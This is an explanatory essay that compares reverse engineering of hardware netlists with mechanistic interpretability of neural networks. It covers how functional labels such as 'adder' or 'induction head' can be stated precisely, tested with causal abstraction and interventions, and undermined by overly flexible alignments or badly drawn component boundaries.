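# What hardware netlist reverse engineering teaches about validating functional labels in neural networks

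## Netlists, neural networks and functional labels

Hardware reverse engineering recovers a circuit's design from the finished device. It centers on the netlist, a list of the circuit's elements and the wires that connect them, without names or module boundaries that explain their purpose. An analyst tries to work out what groups of elements do, for example that forty gates form an adder or that eight storage cells form a counter. Mechanistic interpretability researchers attempt something similar with trained neural networks. They can read every number in a network and want to know what its parts do.

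Chip analysts and interpretability researchers both use functional labels, which are claims that a given part implements a named function. "8-bit adder" and "induction head" are examples. Such labels are much easier to propose than to check. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers in their field have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions. Chip analysts are tempted to make the same mistake, but they have some tools for avoiding it that interpretability researchers lack.

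### Gates, flip-flops and words

A digital circuit works on the values 0 and 1, which its wires carry as voltages. A logic gate takes one or more of these values and produces another. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and a two-input XOR gate when the inputs differ. Gates like these are enough for arithmetic. For example, when two bits are added, an XOR gate produces the sum digit and an AND gate produces the carry. Engineers call such logic combinational, meaning that its output depends only on its present inputs.

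Combinational logic has no memory. MIT OpenCourseWare's *5.1 Annotated Slides* illustrate this with a light controlled by a single push button. The first push turns the light on and the second turns it off. Because the same input has different results, the device must store whether the number of pushes so far is odd or even. The usual storage element is the flip-flop, which holds one bit. Each time the circuit's shared clock signal rises, the flip-flop copies the value at its input and keeps it until the next rise. Between rises, the gates compute the next values from the current ones. A circuit with K flip-flops can have up to 2<sup>K</sup> states, so 8 flip-flops allow 256 states, and 300 allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

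A word is a group of wires or flip-flops that carries one multi-bit value, and a register is a group of flip-flops that stores a word. Registers, adders and multiplexers (switches that pass on one of several inputs) make up the datapath, the part of a chip that stores words and computes with them. Control logic determines what the datapath does on each clock tick, for instance which register takes in a new value. It is often a finite state machine, a subcircuit whose next state depends on its current state and inputs.

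In a netlist, the datapath is repetitive because the circuit processes every bit of a word in much the same way, while control logic looks close to random. Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* that most published methods target the regular structures, which are easy to find and may account for most of the gates. They suspect that the small, irregular remainder holds more of the information about what a chip does.

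### How a readable design becomes a flat netlist

Designers of digital chips usually describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, and synthesis software translates the description into gates. YosysHQ's *Synthesis starter*, a tutorial for the open-source synthesis tool Yosys, follows this translation for a small queue that stores up to 256 bytes and returns them in the order they arrived. One module describes a counter in about ten lines. The counter goes to 0 on reset and, when enabled, adds 1 or returns to 0 after 255. The main module contains two copies of this counter, named "fifo_writer" and "fifo_reader", which track where to write the next byte and where to read the next one. Anyone who knows Verilog can quickly see what the code does.

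The software turns the expression that adds 1 into an adder and the test for 255 into a comparator. The "if" and "else" branches become multiplexers, and the stored address becomes flip-flops. The software then flattens the design, which YosysHQ's manual page *flatten* describes as "replacing cells by their implementation". This removes the box around the reading counter and leaves its contents mixed in with the rest of the design, so that the software can optimise across the old boundaries. In the tutorial it merges the counter's output wire with the memory's address wire, absorbs a multiplexer into the flip-flops behind it, and trims the adder's output from 32 bits to the 8 that the design needs. Later steps translate what is left into the elementary cells of the target chip.

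By then the counter no longer exists as a unit anywhere in the file. Yosys keeps some names in this example, so the address wire is still called "fifo_reader.addr" after flattening. A finished chip carries no names at all, and an analyst must also work without comments, module boundaries or the hierarchy that nested one module inside another (Fyrbiak, Strauß and colleagues, 2017, *Hardware Reverse Engineering*). The grouping of bits into words is gone too, so nothing marks the eight flip-flops that held an address as belonging together among thousands of others. The version of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, that *LADA* (Xu and Pagliarini, 2026) used as a test case had 22,203 flip-flops.

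Position is one trace of the design that does survive in the silicon. Layout software tends to place the flip-flops of one register close together, because short wires reduce delay and power use, and Xu and Pagliarini use the coordinates to help regroup them. Position is only a hint, though, because they found some registers that overlap on the chip and others whose flip-flops are scattered over a wide area.

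A netlist gives an analyst a complete description of a circuit at the gate level. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019) defines a gate-level netlist as a set of gates from a particular gate library together with their interconnections. It can take the form of text or of a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as edges. The library specifies exactly what each type of gate does, so the difficulty lies entirely in working out what thousands or millions of gates do together.

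### Where netlists come from, and who wants them

To get a netlist from a chip, a laboratory removes the package, strips the chip layer by layer and images each layer, usually with an electron microscope. Software joins the images, recognises the gates and traces the wires. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic the customer sets after manufacture by loading a configuration file. That file encodes the netlist, usually in a proprietary format, and researchers have learned to translate parts of it by changing one element of a test design at a time and comparing the resulting files. On a circuit board, the elements are whole chips and other parts, often with printed markings, and the wires are copper tracks that an analyst can follow on X-ray images or with an electrical meter.

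Xu and Pagliarini call the physical recovery of a chip's netlist a well-established procedure with a mature workflow. That may be true of specialised laboratories, but it is less true of public research, according to *SoK*, a systematic survey of 187 papers from across the field by Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026). Most of the chip studies that disclose the manufacturing generation examined chips made with processes introduced between 1999 and 2010, and none examined the newest type of transistor. Dust, uneven polishing and blurred images also cause errors in the recovered netlist, but almost all netlist analysis algorithms assume there are none.

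People reverse engineer chips for different reasons, which require different amounts of understanding. A company that suspects a competitor of infringing a patent needs to find one particular subcircuit. Someone looking for a hardware Trojan, which is malicious logic hidden in a chip during design or manufacture, needs to account for nearly the whole chip because the Trojan could be anywhere. Azriel and colleagues note that this purpose requires comprehensive recovery of the chip's functions. Analysts also look for counterfeits, investigate failures, and reconstruct discontinued parts whose documentation is lost. People who want to copy a design or plant a Trojan can use the same skills. In the United States, a 1984 law expressly permits reverse engineering commercial chips for educational purposes but limits what people may do with the results.

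### The four stages of netlist analysis

Once the netlist has been obtained, Karadağ and colleagues divide the remaining work into four stages, which the Yosys queue can illustrate.

The first is partitioning, in which the analyst sorts the gates into groups that plausibly belong together. A group may be large, such as a processor core, or small, such as a register. It helps, for example, that connections tend to be denser within a module than between modules, and that the flip-flops of one word usually share control signals. In the queue, a successful partition would put the eight flip-flops of the reading address into one group and those of the writing address into another.

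Module identification assigns each group a functional label. An analyst may compare a group's wiring with a library of known patterns, or compare what it computes with the output of a known function. If the analyst has a specific hypothesis, such as that the group is an 8-bit counter with enable and reset, formal verification software can try to prove that the group is equivalent to such a counter.

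Labelling every group in a netlist still leaves only what researchers in the field call a "sea of modules". In algorithmic recovery, the analyst tries to find the procedure that the modules carry out together, which generally means combining the control logic with the datapath. The analyst would recognize the queue as a first-in, first-out buffer because two counters supply the addresses of one memory, and a third word goes up when a byte is written without one being read and down when a byte is read without one being written.

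The last stage is sensemaking, the interpretation of the recovered algorithm in the setting where the device operates. The buffer might smooth traffic from a serial port or collect keystrokes for an attacker, and an analyst cannot tell which from its gates alone. Karadağ and colleagues found this stage almost unexplored, with manual analysis by experts as the only published approach. Most research concerns the first two stages.

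In practice, analysts don't always follow these stages in order. *CRESS* (2026), a scheme for rating attack scenarios in hardware reverse engineering, treats functional analysis as exploratory work that depends on the analyst's target and follows no fixed sequence. Karadağ and colleagues describe methods that partition a netlist and identify its parts at the same time, because recognising an adder also gives good evidence of where its boundaries are.

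### What interpretability researchers put labels on

A neural network is a large mathematical function with parameters called weights, often billions of them. Its developers choose the general architecture and the training procedure, but they don't set the weights by hand. The training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does its task well, and nobody needs to understand how the network does it.

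The simplest unit is the neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output is its activation. Most language models are transformers, networks that cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer updates these lists. Neurons work on each token's list separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives weights to the tokens before it and brings over information mainly from those with the highest weights.

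Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem in attention heads. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature is rarely active. Researchers have therefore looked for units other than the ones the architecture provides.

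Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that learns to reproduce the activations of the larger network. Its hidden layer has a great many units, and training encourages it to use only a few at a time. Each unit corresponds to a direction in the larger network's activation space, and researchers treat these directions as candidate features, such as one that is active on legal text. The reproduction is imperfect, and researchers have no agreed definition of a feature.

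A component is a part of a network that a label can describe, such as a neuron, an attention head or a learned feature. A neural circuit is a set of components said to carry out a task together.

"Induction head" is a good example of a functional label. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2021 for attention heads that predict B after A if A was followed by B earlier in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Ilse Varga" and "Ilse" appears again some paragraphs later. At the second "Ilse", an induction head attends to the token that followed the first one and makes "Varga" a more probable continuation. The particular name does not matter, and one that never occurred in the training data should work as well. A single attention head in a small model such as GPT-2 has about 200,000 weights, so an accurate two-word description of what it does is useful.

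Researchers test whether a component matters for some behaviour by intervening on it. Ablation removes the component's activity, for example by setting it to zero, and measures the change in the network's output. Activation patching replaces the activity with a value recorded on a different input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that reads "the capital of France is" while a component receives the activation it had on "the capital of Italy is". If the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer should be a city.

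### Why compare the two

An analyst with a netlist can read every connection in the chip, just as a researcher with a neural network's weights can read every connection in the network, but neither can read off what any part is for. The researcher has somewhat better information about the connections, because a file of weights is exact and a netlist recovered from images may not be.

Interpretability researchers have long borrowed the language of reverse engineering, mostly from software. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares a trained network with a compiled computer program, which a machine can run but people can hardly read. The network's parameters correspond to the program's instructions, its architecture to the processor, its activations to memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. Compilation usually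 removes the names of variables, so a reverse engineer has to decide how to divide the memory into variables and then find out what each one represents. Olah argues that anyone who studies a network faces the same two problems. Polysemantic neurons make the first one hard. Olah also concludes that understanding a network should be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

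Olah does not discuss chips, so the extension to netlists is an inference, but two similarities give it some support. First, the connections in both a netlist and a neural network are themselves the computation, whereas a program is a sequence of instructions that a separate processor carries out. Second, the stages of the work partly correspond. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering of any kind into decomposing the object, describing what the pieces do and validating the descriptions. The first two stages resemble partitioning and module identification in hardware. Validation is not a separate stage in the hardware scheme, where formal proof is part of identifying a module.

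Neural networks differ considerably from netlists. People designed the chip's modules to perform intended functions, but nobody designed the mechanisms inside a trained network, so there may be no original plan to recover. Activations vary continuously, while signals in a netlist are 0 or 1. Chip analysts start from gates they fully understand, whereas interpretability researchers still disagree about what the basic parts of a network are. A subcircuit can compute exactly the function its label names for every possible input, but a neural component may fit its label only roughly, or only on some inputs, and do something else on the others.

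## Stating a label so that it can be proved wrong

An analyst who calls a group of gates an adder may not know which wires carry the two numbers, which wire in each group is the lowest bit, or whether the gates do something else when a control wire changes. Until the analyst specifies these details, a wrong sum is only weak evidence against the label, because a defender can reply that the wires were in the wrong order or that the circuit was in a different mode.

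### Orderings and conditions

*Template-based circuit understanding* (Gascón, Subramanyan and colleagues, 2014) gives what is probably the most exact published form of a hardware label. The researchers call the task of finding such a label permutation-independent conditional equivalence checking. In slides for a talk on this work, they build up to this task from simpler checks. The simplest compares a subcircuit with a library of known designs, which works only if the analyst already knows which wires correspond. Software can also search for an ordering of the wires that makes the two match. Even this check is too strict for many real subcircuits, which often have no standard function or match one only in some modes. So the researchers also let the software search for a setting of the control inputs under which the two match.

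With a single reference function φ, the resulting claim comes down to this:

∃ v, σ, θ  ∀ x :  θ(F(x, v)) = φ(σ(x))

F is the subcircuit, x is the values on its data inputs, and v is a fixed setting of its control inputs. σ arranges the data wires into ordered words, and θ orders the output wires. In words, there is a control setting and an ordering of the wires for which the subcircuit's output equals the reference function's output for all data.

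"There is" has to come before "whatever the data" so that the same ordering works for all data. If the ordering could change with the data, the output would only need to contain the right number of 1s, and a subcircuit that answered 3 + 1 with 001 instead of 100 could still pass as an adder. Gascón and colleagues also require a condition that the control inputs can meet. Otherwise an analyst could attach a condition that never holds, and any label would be true of any subcircuit.

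Once the analyst has fixed the ordering and the condition, a single wrong output refutes the label. Refuting it under every ordering takes more work. Solvers do this by repeatedly proposing an ordering and searching for an input that gives a wrong output under that ordering.

The paper has a small example with four data wires, i<sub>1</sub> to i<sub>4</sub>, and one control wire, c. The first two data wires form one 2-bit word and the last two form another. When c = 0, the output is 1 if the first word is greater than the second. When c = 1, it is 1 if the first word is greater than or equal to the second. The label "greater than or equal" with the condition c = 1 is exact because it gives the right output for all 16 combinations of data inputs.

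Without the condition, the label is wrong when c = 0 and the two words are equal. This happens on 4 of the 32 inputs, so the label is right on 28, or 88%. Reordering the data wires cannot make the label correct at c = 0, because reordering doesn't change how many data values make a function true. "Greater than" is true for 6 of the 16 data values, and "greater than or equal" is true for 10.

The mapping matters as much as the condition. Suppose the analyst keeps c = 1 but mistakes the high wire for the low one in both words. The label then fails only when the subcircuit compares 1 with 2 or 2 with 1, which a few random tests could easily miss. Gascón and colleagues allow only reordering, but they cite earlier work on comparisons that also ignore phase, meaning that individual wires may be inverted. If inversion is allowed, the subcircuit at c = 0 also matches "greater than or equal" exactly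 once the analyst swaps the words and inverts the output, because "first greater than second" is the opposite of "second greater than or equal to first". The same name can therefore be true of both modes, and a reader needs the mapping and the condition to tell which behaviour the analyst means.

A library of known designs also falls short because real designs contain functions nobody would think to include in it. One of the test subcircuits, taken from a real design, has 170 wires, 120 cells and 30 inputs, six of them control inputs. It is a 22-bit counter with reset and hold that counts modulo 2<sup>20</sup> + 2<sup>21</sup>, so it returns to 0 after 3,145,728 steps. A designer could describe it in fewer than ten lines of VHDL, a hardware description language. But a library would need an entry for this exact modulus, and about two million different moduli require exactly 22 bits.

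The researchers use a template, in which the analyst writes down the general shape of the function using operations on words, such as addition and comparison. The solver then fills in the orderings and control settings. One template describes a unit that adds two words under one control setting and compares them under another. The same orderings must work for both functions, which makes an accidental match less likely. A template doesn't have to cover every control setting, so an analyst can explain one mode and leave the others for later.

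### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers have a comparable definition in causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system. The comparison with hardware labels is an inference, since none of the causal abstraction papers discussed here draws it. The algorithm takes the place of the reference function. The mapping, called an alignment, pairs each variable of the algorithm with some part of the network's activity and translates the values of one into values of the other. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions need not show where in the network each variable is. An alignment that assigns separate parts of the network to separate variables supplies that information.

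*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within the first pair, "same" or "different", also holds within the second. An obvious algorithm computes B<sub>1</sub>, whether the first two objects match, and B<sub>2</sub>, whether the last two match, and then checks whether B<sub>1</sub> equals B<sub>2</sub>. The paper also gives a tiny hand-built network for the task. Two of its neurons compute x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> − x<sub>1</sub>, with negative results set to zero. If the two inputs are equal, both neurons are at zero, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The alignment for B<sub>1</sub> therefore maps equal activity in the two neurons to "same" and unequal activity to "different".

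Researchers test such an alignment with activation patching, called an interchange intervention in this setting. Suppose the input is two diamonds followed by a smiling face and a frowning face. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is no. The researcher then replaces the activity that supposedly carries B<sub>1</sub> with the corresponding activity from another input, whose first two objects differ. In the algorithm, both pairs now count as "different", so the network's answer should change to yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

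Trained networks are less tidy than the hand-built one. Geiger and colleagues report that earlier work on a network trained for this task found no sets of neurons that could serve as B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub>, but rotating the activation space revealed both. Researchers usually find such rotations by distributed alignment search, which keeps the network and the algorithm fixed and trains the rotation until swaps have the predicted effects. A hardware solver also searches for a mapping that makes the label true, but it must then prove that the match holds for every input.

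Hardware and neural networks also differ in what a label describes, which explains why alignments need so much freedom. A hardware label usually concerns only inputs and outputs, so two circuits with different internals can both be adders. Their input and output wires carry 0s and 1s. The input-output behaviour of a whole neural network is usually easy to observe, but a label for one of its components is a claim about the inside of the network. The component's inputs and outputs are long lists of numbers, and someone has to decide what they represent before they can be compared with anything.

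### Conditions in neural networks

Interpretability researchers can attach conditions to labels too. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) dealt with imperfect matches by looking for the largest set of examples on which every swap worked in both directions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a method for finding where a label holds.

The researchers trained GPT-2 small to compute "(o<sub>1</sub> and o<sub>2</sub>) or o<sub>3</sub>" from three true-or-false facts about its input. At one place in layer 7, the results of swaps matched the label "carries the final answer" about 78% of the time, so the label could pass for roughly correct. The researchers sorted the inputs by whether swaps between them worked. The group where swaps worked consisted mainly of inputs for which o<sub>1</sub> and o<sub>2</sub> were not both true. For those inputs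 the final answer is o<sub>3</sub>, so a component that follows only o<sub>3</sub> appears to carry the whole answer.

This is much like the comparator at 28 out of 32, where the label is right under a condition but its overall score is mediocre. The comparator's condition is the value of a wire, which can be read before looking at the output. Li and colleagues instead get their condition by collecting the cases where the label succeeded, and almost any label looks good when judged only on those cases. They therefore train a classifier to predict which group a new input will fall into. In this task the classifier could do so from the truth values of o<sub>1</sub>, o<sub>2</sub> and o<sub>3</sub>, which makes the condition a usable part of the label.

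Narrowing a label's condition also reduces the number of inputs it explains. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) describes models that use different intermediate variables for different inputs, and none for some inputs. A model with no intermediate variables is trivially faithful because it specifies nothing about the inside of the network. The paper therefore reports how many examples the models with intermediate variables explain at each level of faithfulness.

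### Putting the permitted error into the definition

Few neural labels hold without exception, so a label also needs a stated error tolerance. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) includes one in its definition of a valid description. The definition divides a network and its proposed description into the same number of successive steps. An abstraction function translates the network's activity into the description's symbols, and a concretization function translates symbols back into activity. The description is valid with error ε if each of four axioms holds with probability at least 1 − ε for inputs drawn from a stated distribution.

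Two axioms compare internal states. After each step, the network's translated activity must match the description's state, both when the description has run from the beginning and when it has replaced the network for that step alone. The other two compare the network's final answers. The answer must stay the same when the description replaces everything up to a given step and when it replaces only that step. Checking from the beginning matters because small errors in separate steps can build up.

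The paper applies the axioms to a small transformer trained on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of two-part conditions, such as "x<sub>0</sub> or not x<sub>2</sub>", can all be true together. It describes the network's first block as reading the text into a list of clauses, and the second as trying out assignments of true and false to the variables. If "x or y" counts as the same clause as "y or x", the first block's clauses matched the description on the entire test set, which puts ε below 0.00004 with 95% confidence. If the order matters, ε rises to 0.849, so whoever proposes the label has to say when two values count as equal.

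Palumbo and colleagues had two descriptions of 34 important neurons in the second block. In the simpler one, each neuron becomes active if any of a certain set of assignments satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees. The simpler description is better at predicting the network's final answers (an ε of 0.003 against 0.013) but clearly worse at predicting which neurons are active (0.309 against 0.182). A test of outputs alone would have favoured the less accurate account of the neurons. Palumbo and colleagues see this weakness in interchange intervention accuracy and in causal scrubbing, a related method based on replacing activity.

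They regard their axioms as necessary conditions that may not always be sufficient. In a second network, which does modular addition, the published description matched perfectly when any two internal states with the same later effects counted as equal. When they instead compared the states of one step after rounding them to one decimal place, ε was 1, the worst possible value.

### Mappings that can fit anything

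All of this assumes that the mapping only translates between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables, but it can do far more. The mapping, or alignment, is normally an invertible function applied to the activity of each layer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers allow every invertible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task is a perfect causal abstraction of any network that solves the task.

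The proof needs further assumptions, which the paper considers reasonable. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of all texts is. Every layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart, and must have some pattern of activity that leads to each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. Roughly speaking, the alignment can then act as an enormous lookup table. It identifies the inputs from the activity, and after a swap it supplies activity that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. Nearly all the structure of the algorithm is in the alignment, which the paper calls a form of extreme overfitting.

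A proof that such an alignment exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so they also tried training small reversible neural networks as alignments. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations fitted the algorithm well in the early layers of a trained network and much worse in the third. With the more flexible alignments, the fit was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer suggested where the network carries out the algorithm. Even an untrained network with random weights reached more than 80%.

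Further experiments used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences in which one person gives something to another. The model has to continue with the receiver's name. The algorithm's only intermediate variable is whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned. Only the larger models tested learn this task, yet flexible alignments fitted models of every size, and the fit was perfect when the weights were random. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, begins to master the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer alignment gave nearly perfect accuracy at every step examined, including before training began. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it does not cover the fits to models that had not learned it.

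Only one algorithm failed. It begins by copying the first object, and it never got much above 50% under any alignment. The paper attributes this to the limited capacity of its alignment networks, so the claim about "any algorithm" is still about what is possible in principle.

Hardware labels largely escape this problem because their mappings can't compute anything. Reordering and inverting wires never combines two signals into a third. For a subcircuit with four inputs and one output, there are 24 ways to order the inputs, 16 ways to invert some of them and 2 choices for the output, so at most 768 mappings. There are 65,536 possible functions, which means that a given reference function can match at most about 1% of them. With five inputs, the figure is 7,680 out of more than four billion. Trying several control settings adds a few more chances of an accidental match, but nothing on the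 scale that a free alignment allows. (This contrast is an inference, as Sutter and colleagues do not discuss hardware.)

Interpretability researchers can't adopt the hardware rule as it is, because allowing only individual neurons as variables would exclude the rotated variables that Geiger and colleagues describe, and probably many others that are real. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers some hope of a stricter standard. It gives conditions, including a sufficiently hard task, under which the individual axes of two networks must match except for their order and scale. But that result doesn't cover the match between a network and an algorithm, which is what testing a label requires.

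### Replies to the result

Researchers could allow only linear alignments. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear alignments fitted well only once the model had learned the task, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they can't formalize the intuition. They recommend deciding case by case, and using linear alignments when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant features linearly.

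Requiring an alignment to be linear doesn't fully guard against false labels. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a thought experiment in which a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are" is given an extra neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female, but it has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. An alignment can still pick a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Swapping activity along that halfway direction turns a difference in gender into a change of verb, so the model appears to choose the verb by gender.

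The paper proves that this can happen with linear alignments and, under stricter assumptions, with rotations, and it reports cases in real models. One case affected a plausible label. Llama 3.1 8B is over 99% accurate at adding two-digit numbers, and other researchers had proposed that such a model contains a variable for carrying the one. Rotations alone did not find one, but an only slightly more flexible alignment did. Replacing the "carry" in 27 + 64 with that of 18 + 11, which has none, should turn 91 into 81, and swaps of this kind mostly worked. Yet removing the two dimensions identified as the "carry" lowered accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly seems to need them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for removed parts. The same approach could also make the "carry" change the sum by amounts other than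 ten.

Geiger and colleagues, by contrast, accept the theorem. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a naive definition of "implementing a computation", practically everything implements every computation. They give the example of a system that computes the final answer from all four objects in one step and separately computes B<sub>1</sub>. It never computes B<sub>2</sub>, but one can reconstruct B<sub>2</sub> from B<sub>1</sub> and the answer, so under a sufficiently free mapping the system implements the three-step algorithm.

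They are willing to call that implementation, because the mapping lets a researcher control the system in the way the algorithm predicts, but they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. A good explanation should help people predict what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, and a mapping foreign to the way the network works is unlikely to help. They cite work in which variables found with linear alignments helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

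An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this view. Alignments trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with entirely different names, but they worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would not have revealed this failure. Testing on new inputs is probably the best check available when the mapping is flexible, but it can refute a label only if someone has stated beforehand which inputs the label covers.

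### What a complete label states

To let others refute a label, its author has to state the part, the inputs covered, any condition, the mapping, the reference function and the permitted error. The comparator and the first block of the 2-SAT network illustrate this.

| Item | Comparator (Gascón and colleagues) | First block of the 2-SAT network (Palumbo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Part | The gates between the five inputs and the output | The first block, read at the end of each clause |
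| Inputs covered | All 16 values of the data wires | Random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables |
| Condition | c = 1 | None |
| Mapping | i<sub>1</sub>i<sub>2</sub> is the first word and i<sub>3</sub>i<sub>4</sub> the second, high bit first | Each activity pattern stands for the clause whose typical pattern it most resembles |
| Reference function | Greater than or equal | Split the text into clauses, ignoring the order within each clause |
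| Permitted error | None | Under 0.004% for the clauses, about 4% for the network's answer when the description replaces the block |

The neural label needs two error figures because it is easier to read the right clauses out of the block than to replace the block without disturbing the rest of the network. A name alone, such as "induction head", fills in only the row for the reference function, and does so loosely.

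## Deciding where the component begins and ends

To test a label, an analyst must first isolate the labelled part of the netlist or network, and drawing the boundary in the wrong place can make a correct label fail. If an analyst finds an 8-bit adder but leaves out the gates for the lowest bit, no ordering of the wires will make the remaining gates add 8-bit numbers. Chip analysts have several ways to draw the boundary, most of which use regularities that designers and their software leave in the netlist.

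### Cutting where there are few wires

Some methods treat the netlist as a graph and look for groups of gates with many wires within each group and few between groups. The simplest rule is to cut as few wires as possible, but this tends to separate single gates at the edge of the graph. The normalized cut avoids this by dividing the weight of the wires between two groups by the weight of the wires within each. A lone gate has no wires within its group, so cutting it off scores badly.

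The Louvain method starts with every gate in its own group. It then merges neighbouring groups as long as this raises modularity, which measures how many more wires fall inside groups than chance would produce. Azriel and colleagues describe a version for chips that gives wires different weights according to signal type, distance and position in the graph. It also has a setting that controls the size and number of groups. This setting differed in each case study, and an analyst with an unknown chip has little basis for choosing it.

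Normalized cut and Louvain both rely on the assumption that dense wiring marks a module, which Azriel and colleagues described in 2021 as unproven. In the simplest kind of 32-bit adder, for example, a single carry wire connects each bit position to the next, so cutting the adder in half breaks only one wire. Separating the whole adder from its surroundings breaks at least 96, because it has two 32-bit inputs and a 32-bit output. An algorithm that uses only density may therefore group the gates by bit position and never find the adder.

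### Grouping flip-flops into registers

Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*, group only the flip-flops, not the gates. Their software, DANA, replaces all the logic between two flip-flops with an arrow showing that data can flow from one to the other. Flip-flops can share a group only if they have the same clock and control signals, such as enable and reset, and belong to the same stage, meaning roughly that data reaches them at the same point on its way through the chip.

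Within these limits, DANA applies nine grouping steps. Some merge groups that receive data from or send data to the same groups. Others split a group whose members have different neighbours, or merge groups with the same control signals or similar numbers of neighbours. No single step is reliable. For example, unrelated registers often share a reset signal. DANA therefore runs every combination of two steps and takes a vote among the results. When several groups have nearly equal votes, it picks the one that leaves the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight. DANA repeats the process from the resulting grouping and stops when a grouping recurs. The user doesn't have to set any thresholds, but the built-in preference for groups of at least eight is a guess about how designers use registers.

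Albartus and colleagues tested DANA on nine open designs, each in one version for FPGAs and one for custom chips. They scored it by normalized mutual information (NMI), which compares a proposed grouping U with the true grouping V. The usual formula is

NMI(U, V) = I(U; V) / ½(H(U) + H(V))

where I is the information that the two groupings share and H is the entropy of each. Identical groupings score 1. DANA scored between 0.67 and 0.99, with 13 of the 18 netlists at 0.90 or above. When the researchers also supplied the register sizes they expected, such as 32 bits for a 32-bit processor, the range was 0.87 to 0.99.

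These scores are good but less impressive than they look. If a chip's 22,000 flip-flops all belonged to 32-bit registers, putting each flip-flop in its own group would still score about 0.79. That useless grouping would also get a perfect 1 for purity, a companion score that falls only when a group mixes flip-flops from different registers.

Low scores can also be misleading. In a design for the DES cipher, DANA merged each round's 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers into one 120-bit register. The purity was only 0.48, yet the output correctly showed all 16 rounds of the cipher. The 0.67 came from a SHA-3 design in which DANA had split one large register into pieces of about 32 bits. Albartus and colleagues take their ground truth from the designers' register names and call it an approximation. Karadağ and colleagues could not reproduce DANA's key results, though they attribute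 such failures to missing materials, such as netlists or scoring tools.

Even an imperfect grouping can save a lot of work. OpenTitan's program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, needs only 31 flip-flops because the lowest bit of the address is always 0. Telling DANA to favour 31-bit registers narrowed the search from about 22,000 flip-flops to 17 registers.

### Following a word through the gates

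An analyst who knows one word can use the gates around it to find others. *WordRev* (2013) presented a method for finding words and tested it on a chip design of about 400,000 cells. In *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues (2013) describe the "guess and check" procedure that such tools use to extend a known word. The starting words are the inputs and outputs of repetitive structures the software has already recognised, such as adders and multiplexers.

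To guess a new word, the software examines the gates that the known word feeds. It groups their outputs by gate type and by which input the word enters, and each group becomes a possible new word. It then lists nearby wires that influence every bit of the new word, because these may control whether the known word passes through the gates.

The check is a simulation with five symbols. The symbols 0 and 1 have their usual meaning, D stands for a bit of the known word, which may be 0 or 1, not-D stands for the opposite of that bit, and X stands for an unknown value. An AND gate with inputs D and 1 outputs D, because the output always equals the bit. With inputs X and 0, it outputs 0 whatever X is.

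In Subramanyan and colleagues' example, a subcircuit has two 3-bit words, u and v, and a control wire c. The output w is the inverse of u when c = 0 and the inverse of v when c = 1. If u is the known word, each of its bits becomes D and each bit of v becomes X. Suppose the subcircuit computes each bit of w with two AND gates followed by an OR gate and an inverter. The simulation then runs as follows for every bit.

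| Control | AND gate for u | AND gate for v | Output bit of w |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | D and 1 = D | X and 0 = 0 | not (D or 0) = not-D |
| c = 1 | D and 0 = 0 | X and 1 = X | not (0 or X) = X |

With c = 0, all three output bits are not-D, so w carries the inverse of u and the software accepts w as a word. With c = 1, the outputs are unknown and the check fails. Because D stands for both 0 and 1, one simulation covers all eight values of u. The software can then repeat the process from w, and can also work backwards from a word to the gates that feed it.

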